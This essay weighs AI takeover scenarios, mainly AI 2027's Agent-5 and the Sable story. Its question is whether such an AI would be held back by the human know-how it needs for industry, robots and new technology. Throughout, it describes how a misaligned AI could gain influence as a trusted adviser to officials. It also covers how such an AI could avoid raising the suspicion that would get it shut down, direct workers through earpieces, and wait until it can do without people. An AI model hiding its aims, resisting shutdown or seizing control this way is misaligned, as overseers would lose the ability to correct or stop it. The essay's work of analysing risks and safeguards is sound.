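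Events in *AI 2027* happen sooner than in its authors' median forecasts. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, superintelligence would arrive around the middle of 2029 instead of December 2027. The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the authors' forecasts slightly earlier again.

Neither plot comes with a list of the know-how it requires, but most of it is easy to work out.

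| Stage | Know-how required | Who has it now | How soon feedback comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining money and influence | How to advise and lobby; who wants what | Books, company files, the officials themselves | Minutes for a conversation, months for a policy |
| Directing people | How to split a job into steps and spot mistakes | Manuals, supervisors, skilled workers for hire | Seconds to days |
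| Building industry | How to run mines, factories and power stations | Companies and their staff | Days for a part, months or years for a plant |
| Inventing new technology | Designs for much better robots or microscopic factories | Nobody | Hours to years, depending on the experiment |
| Doing without humans | How to do and repair everything people now do and repair | Millions of workers around the world | Sometimes only when something breaks |

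### Influence through useful advice

Agent-5 starts inside a rich company, so it doesn't need to earn money in secret. It can also read the company's messages and email, which makes it better at office politics than any group of employees. Later, senior officials talk to it for hours every day. Within a few months it knows everything important happening in the company and the US government.

This is a plausible way to obtain the local knowledge that published text leaves out, because officials would have to share it to get useful help. Cortés had to find interpreters before he could get similar information through them.

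The general political skill involved is ordinary. Kokotajlo and his colleagues deliberately avoid making Agent-5 able to talk people into anything it likes. They write that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as "a typical corporate lobbyist". Many people have that skill, and much has been written about it. An adviser can also practise safely, since a poor suggestion about a bill loses the adviser only a little trust.

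An AI would find it harder to know what would make officials suspicious enough to shut it down. No AI could practise this, and nobody has written a reliable guide. Today's shop agents, which believed forged documents and gave away their stock, would do badly. Kraus thinks the Sable story makes this stage too easy. In the story, hundreds of companies adopt Sable uncritically, there are no meaningful AI regulations, and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. People who had lived through years of smaller incidents would probably have learned to suspect an AI.

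### Workers with earpieces

In *AI 2027*, the United States and China set up special economic zones for new factories, and people who have lost their jobs move there for very high pay. Agent-5 instructs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses in every detail of construction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a more modest version, in which management software hires people through gig platforms and sends a message telling someone to move 47 boxes to a particular loading dock. The software needs human workers only until robots are good enough to replace them.

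*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes three successive stages of very rapid industrial growth: AI-directed human labour, fully autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things on a tiny scale. Davidson and Hadshar think the first stage alone could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years, because manual workers today are much less productive than they could be. An expert who watched a worker all day could prevent many mistakes, but no company can afford an expert for every worker.

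This arrangement requires less know-how than it might seem to, because the procedure the AI needs is often in a manual and the worker supplies the physical skill. The novices in the laboratory trial gained little from a model's advice, but an AI watching through a worker's glasses would notice some of what a beginner fails to report and could correct the next movement.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist with a master's degree in computer science, wrote in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* in late 2023 that people will not want to help an AI "unless they understand what they're being asked to do and why". That is a serious obstacle to recruiting accomplices openly, but a much smaller one to building a factory, since the workers would know what they were building and would have no reason to ask for more information. Most Manhattan Project workers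 did not know they were helping to make a bomb.

### Robots, mirrors and things nobody has invented

By the end of 2028, the zones in *AI 2027* produce a million robots a month. In a 2026 debate with Lee, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra put current production of humanoid robots at roughly 10,000 a year (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*). To reach twelve million a year, production would have to double a little more than ten times, which would take just over ten years if it doubled every year.

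*AI 2027* reaches mass production of robots sooner by converting existing factories, as many countries did in the Second World War, and assumes that superintelligent managers could do this about five times as fast. The manufacturing capacity exists. According to the notes to *AI 2027*, Tesla's Shanghai factory makes 750,000 vehicles a year, each weighing about two tonnes. Sixteen such factories would make as many vehicles a year as the zones would make robots, and a robot is much lighter than a car.

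Nobody yet has a robot worth making in such numbers. Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoids are not very useful but disagree about why. Cotra suspects that the main problem is their software, as it was with self-driving cars. Lee points to their hands, which cannot match the human sense of touch, and to the cost of repairs, because a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor is not worth buying. If Cotra is right, better reasoning could help a lot, because an AI can practise controlling a robot in simulation. If Lee is right, engineers will have to build better joints and run them until they fail, and even a superintelligence would have to wait for some of those tests.

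Factories also depend on know-how that no single employee has. In a September 2026 essay on his blog, Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith gives the example of Zeiss, a German company that makes mirrors for the machines that print advanced computer chips. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith thinks nobody, even at Zeiss, knows exactly how the company does it. Each employee has different tricks and may not be aware of all of them, so a rival cannot steal the method by hacking the company or hiring a few of its staff.

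This looks like the best kind of evidence for premise 3, but Smith expects AI to weaken the obstacle. A company could give its workers glasses and gloves that record what they do, and put sensors throughout the plant. An AI could then compare thousands of small variations and suggest improvements, some of which would work. Smith says this depends more on handling huge amounts of data quickly than on raw intelligence. The glasses that Agent-5 uses to instruct skilled people could also collect the tacit knowledge it would need to replace them. Agent-5 would still need access to the plant, and the recordings would miss what workers feel through their fingers unless gloves could measure it.

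But no worker anywhere knows how to make Sable's microscopic factories. Lee raised this problem with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had imagined something similar in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Lee expected that building such devices would take years of trial and error and extremely expensive machinery. He cited Thomas Edison, who tried 1,600 materials in search of a good light-bulb filament. Bostrom replied that a smarter designer could choose a structure that did not depend on exact measurements, much as Lego bricks click into place without anyone measuring them.

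Yudkowsky and Soares suggest something similar in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an AI could take its ten best guesses and build a device that works whichever is right. Engineers did this with the GPS satellites, which could run their clocks with or without Einstein's correction. This works well for one uncertainty with two possible answers. Ten such uncertainties have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and if they affect one another, it may be impossible to build a device that works in every case. A robust design can therefore replace some experiments, but the designer has to know what is uncertain.

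Their other example is the Human Genome Project, which scientists finished early and $300 million under budget because they kept improving their methods. They mapped most of the genome in the last two years. This shows that clever people can remove bottlenecks, but the project still took 13 of the 15 years planned. Kraus accepts that an AI's methods could speed up research a great deal, but doubts that they would make self-replicating factories easy, especially for an AI that was only moderately superhuman. Hardly anyone has tried to estimate carefully how quickly an AI could develop such technology. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes that researchers pick a specific technology, state their assumptions about the AI, and work out how long development would take. Until somebody does that for Sable's factories, they will remain the least supported stage of either story.

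### Could AI survive without people?

An AI that killed everyone would lose its power supply unless machines could keep it running. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes the point at which an AI would no longer face this danger, when a population of AI systems could maintain itself and grow forever without human help. The systems would have to mine quartz, make chips, run power stations and repair whatever broke. In her debate with Lee, Cotra gave better than even odds that such a population will exist within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

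Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thought the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine. Cotra replied that developers will have trained AI systems on much of this work by the time of a takeover, because automating it is profitable. She added that if the systems are good enough at learning, they can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

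Lee's experts disappear before anyone has learned from them, much as the Polar Inuit lost their kayaks along with the people who knew how to make them. An AI that planned ahead would keep the experts at work until it had learned what they know. Agent-5 and its successor do wait. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030 because by then it would have automated enough of the economy to survive without them. Sable takes a greater risk by causing a plague before it has its own factories, since somebody has to keep the power stations running until then.

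*AI 2027* acknowledges that in mid-2028 Agent-5 has worked in most professions for only a few months. It argues that Agent-5 would make up for this by reading every book on every subject, reasoning at great length about each decision and learning faster than any human, so people would stay better at some niche skills only briefly. The reading would help least with the knowledge that Zeiss and the chip factories depend on. For that, the scenario relies on Agent-5 learning quickly inside real plants, which is possible but largely untested.

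### Knowledge and tools outside the machine

Lee argued more broadly that knowledge, unlike computing power, cannot be moved from one use to another. A company can switch a chip from translating French to designing rockets, but knowing French literature does not help anyone design a rocket. He therefore expected rocket companies to have the best AI for rockets and chip companies the best AI for chips, with no single system ahead in everything. He also thought armies and weapons makers would be unlikely to share what they know with a rogue AI. He compared people who fear superintelligence to the central planners whom the economist Friedrich Hayek criticised in 1945. Hayek argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people and that no planner can collect it.

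But Hayek also pointed to market prices, which would let an AI with money order a motor without knowing how to make one. The robot economy in *AI 2027* depends heavily on such trade with people at first. Hayek's objection to central planning applies better to the later period, when Agent-5 centrally plans its zones and has fewer human suppliers. Even then, Agent-5 would have far more information about its own machines than any ministry ever had about a national economy.

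Lee also predicted in 2023 that AI would often level off around human performance, just as a student who has reached the frontier of physics after 20 textbooks would learn little from another 180. This prediction has turned out to be wrong in mathematics. Smith mentions that an AI model recently disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. But mathematics does not require slow trial and error, so this result does not refute Lee's claims about fields that do.

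The philosopher Magnus Vinding objects to the word "intelligence". In *When Machines Improve Machines* and a longer critique published with it, he distinguishes cognitive ability from the ability to achieve goals, which he thinks belongs to a whole economy of people and tools. He argues that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, their cars would go no faster and their power stations would produce no more electricity. Most engines and energy technologies already reach 15–40% of the efficiency that physics allows, so even perfect engineers could improve their efficiency only about 2.5 to 7 times. If a million times as many agents started writing software, hardware and energy would become the bottleneck.

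This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could grow powerful by thinking alone, but a weaker reason to doubt a takeover. The robot economy in *AI 2027* grows by building more machines, which don't have to be much more efficient. More importantly, an AI could gain control of the existing economy without first improving it, as Pizarro did when he gave orders through a captive emperor. Vinding finds such control extremely hard to imagine, because so many people cooperate to run modern infrastructure. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 gains control by becoming the adviser those people consult.

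The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likewise warn against treating intelligence as power. In a passage Smith quotes, they argue that chance limits how accurate many predictions can be, and that people are already close to that limit. They expect that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections. If they are right, an AI could not predict exactly how a government would react to its plan, however well it reasoned. But the government could not predict the AI any better. The AI could also favor plans that work under many different reactions, though there would be fewer such plans.

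Smith believes that superintelligence, or something that deserves the name, has already arrived, yet "the world remains much the same". People still commute, look at screens and get paid. Productivity has grown well but not amazingly, and the United States has more long-distance lorry drivers than it did ten years ago. This counts against the idea that a sufficiently clever machine would transform the world at once. It counts less against *AI 2027*, in which AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024 by late 2027, but unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year. In that scenario, the physical economy changes later, after the government has come to trust the AI.

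### Many ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky argues in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* that AIs with roughly human abilities would have the advantage if they worked together, far outnumbered people and controlled more resources. The danger he describes therefore does not depend on a single brilliant mind, which is what most of these objections concern.

The number of AIs could grow very quickly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5 times a year, and that the number of copies of a given model each unit of computing power can run grows about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would multiply the number of copies by about 25 each year. If the AIs initially did as much research as all human scientists, on this trend they would do 625 times as much two years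 later. Karnofsky's AIs could specialise, as people do, so none would have to know everything, but they would still lack bodies and have to wait for experiments.

An AI that businesses and governments already use is also unlike the newcomer in Levy's argument, who arrives with only reasoning ability. It may schedule a port's deliveries, answer a ministry's letters and help design next year's chips. This work teaches it which suppliers are unreliable and which rules everyone ignores, and gives it daily feedback. Premise 3 is much weaker for such an AI than for Sable in the weeks after its escape. Lee's armies might refuse to share their secrets with a rogue AI, but in *AI 2027* armies share them with an adviser they believe is loyal.

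The best answer to this is Kraus's argument that billions of other capable AI agents with the same kinds of inside knowledge could exist by the time a superintelligence appears, and that some might help people resist. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side. The disagreement then depends on the agents' loyalties rather than on practical knowledge.

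### When delay becomes prevention

The need for human know-how slows a takeover in *AI 2027* but does not stop it. Agent-5's makers forecast superintelligence for December 2027, and the AIs do not turn on humanity until the middle of 2030. Agent-5 could try to seize power openly much sooner, but people could still shut it down, so it prefers a reliable plan to a quick one. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that it would lose almost nothing by waiting a few years, compared with what it hopes to gain. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* similarly concludes that faster industrial growth would let an AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to takeover depend on new physical infrastructure. The paper says robot technology probably doubles in efficiency only every one to four years, much more slowly than AI software.

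A delay prevents a takeover only if people use it or something else happens in the meantime. They might discover what the AI wants, replace it with a safer one, or agree to stop. Discovery is more likely if the AI has to work through people, because any supplier, worker or official might notice a problem and report it. Kokotajlo's team has since published a plan for gaining more time, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which is described in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Under the plan, the United States and China agree on a verified limit, so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a decade of safety work.

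Waiting can also make people more dependent on the AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the legal right and the physical means to switch an AI off but find it very hard to do so because it has no other way to run its hospital or deliveries. Staff who no longer do a job forget how to do it, so the know-how that once made them necessary to the AI would then exist mainly in the AI. The paper recommends keeping human experts, separate backup systems and tested plans for switching over, all of which cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong.

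Cotra would like researchers to track how many people it takes to keep AI systems running. She guesses that it takes tens of millions today, and Lee agreed. They disagreed about how far the number could fall before robots can do everything. Cotra suggested that a few thousand people might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Lee thought that far too low, because people would still have to be at places such as a mine in Chile, or get into a crawl space to reach a cable. He accepts that an AI could run a whole society by directing people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before it could do without them, but he hopes they would refuse.

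The number of people an AI needs affects how it could get their help. If it needs tens of millions, it needs a working economy and broad consent, or at least broad ignorance of its aims. If it needs only a few hundred, Cotra warns, it could manage with people it had coerced or won over. Experience so far suggests the number will fall slowly. Lee visited a company with sidewalk delivery robots six years ago and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal, but the robots are still not everywhere, and Waymo will need years to replace most taxis even though its cars can now drive themselves. Neither company had a superintelligence to manage its expansion, so these cases are better evidence about the next few years than about the zones in *AI 2027*.
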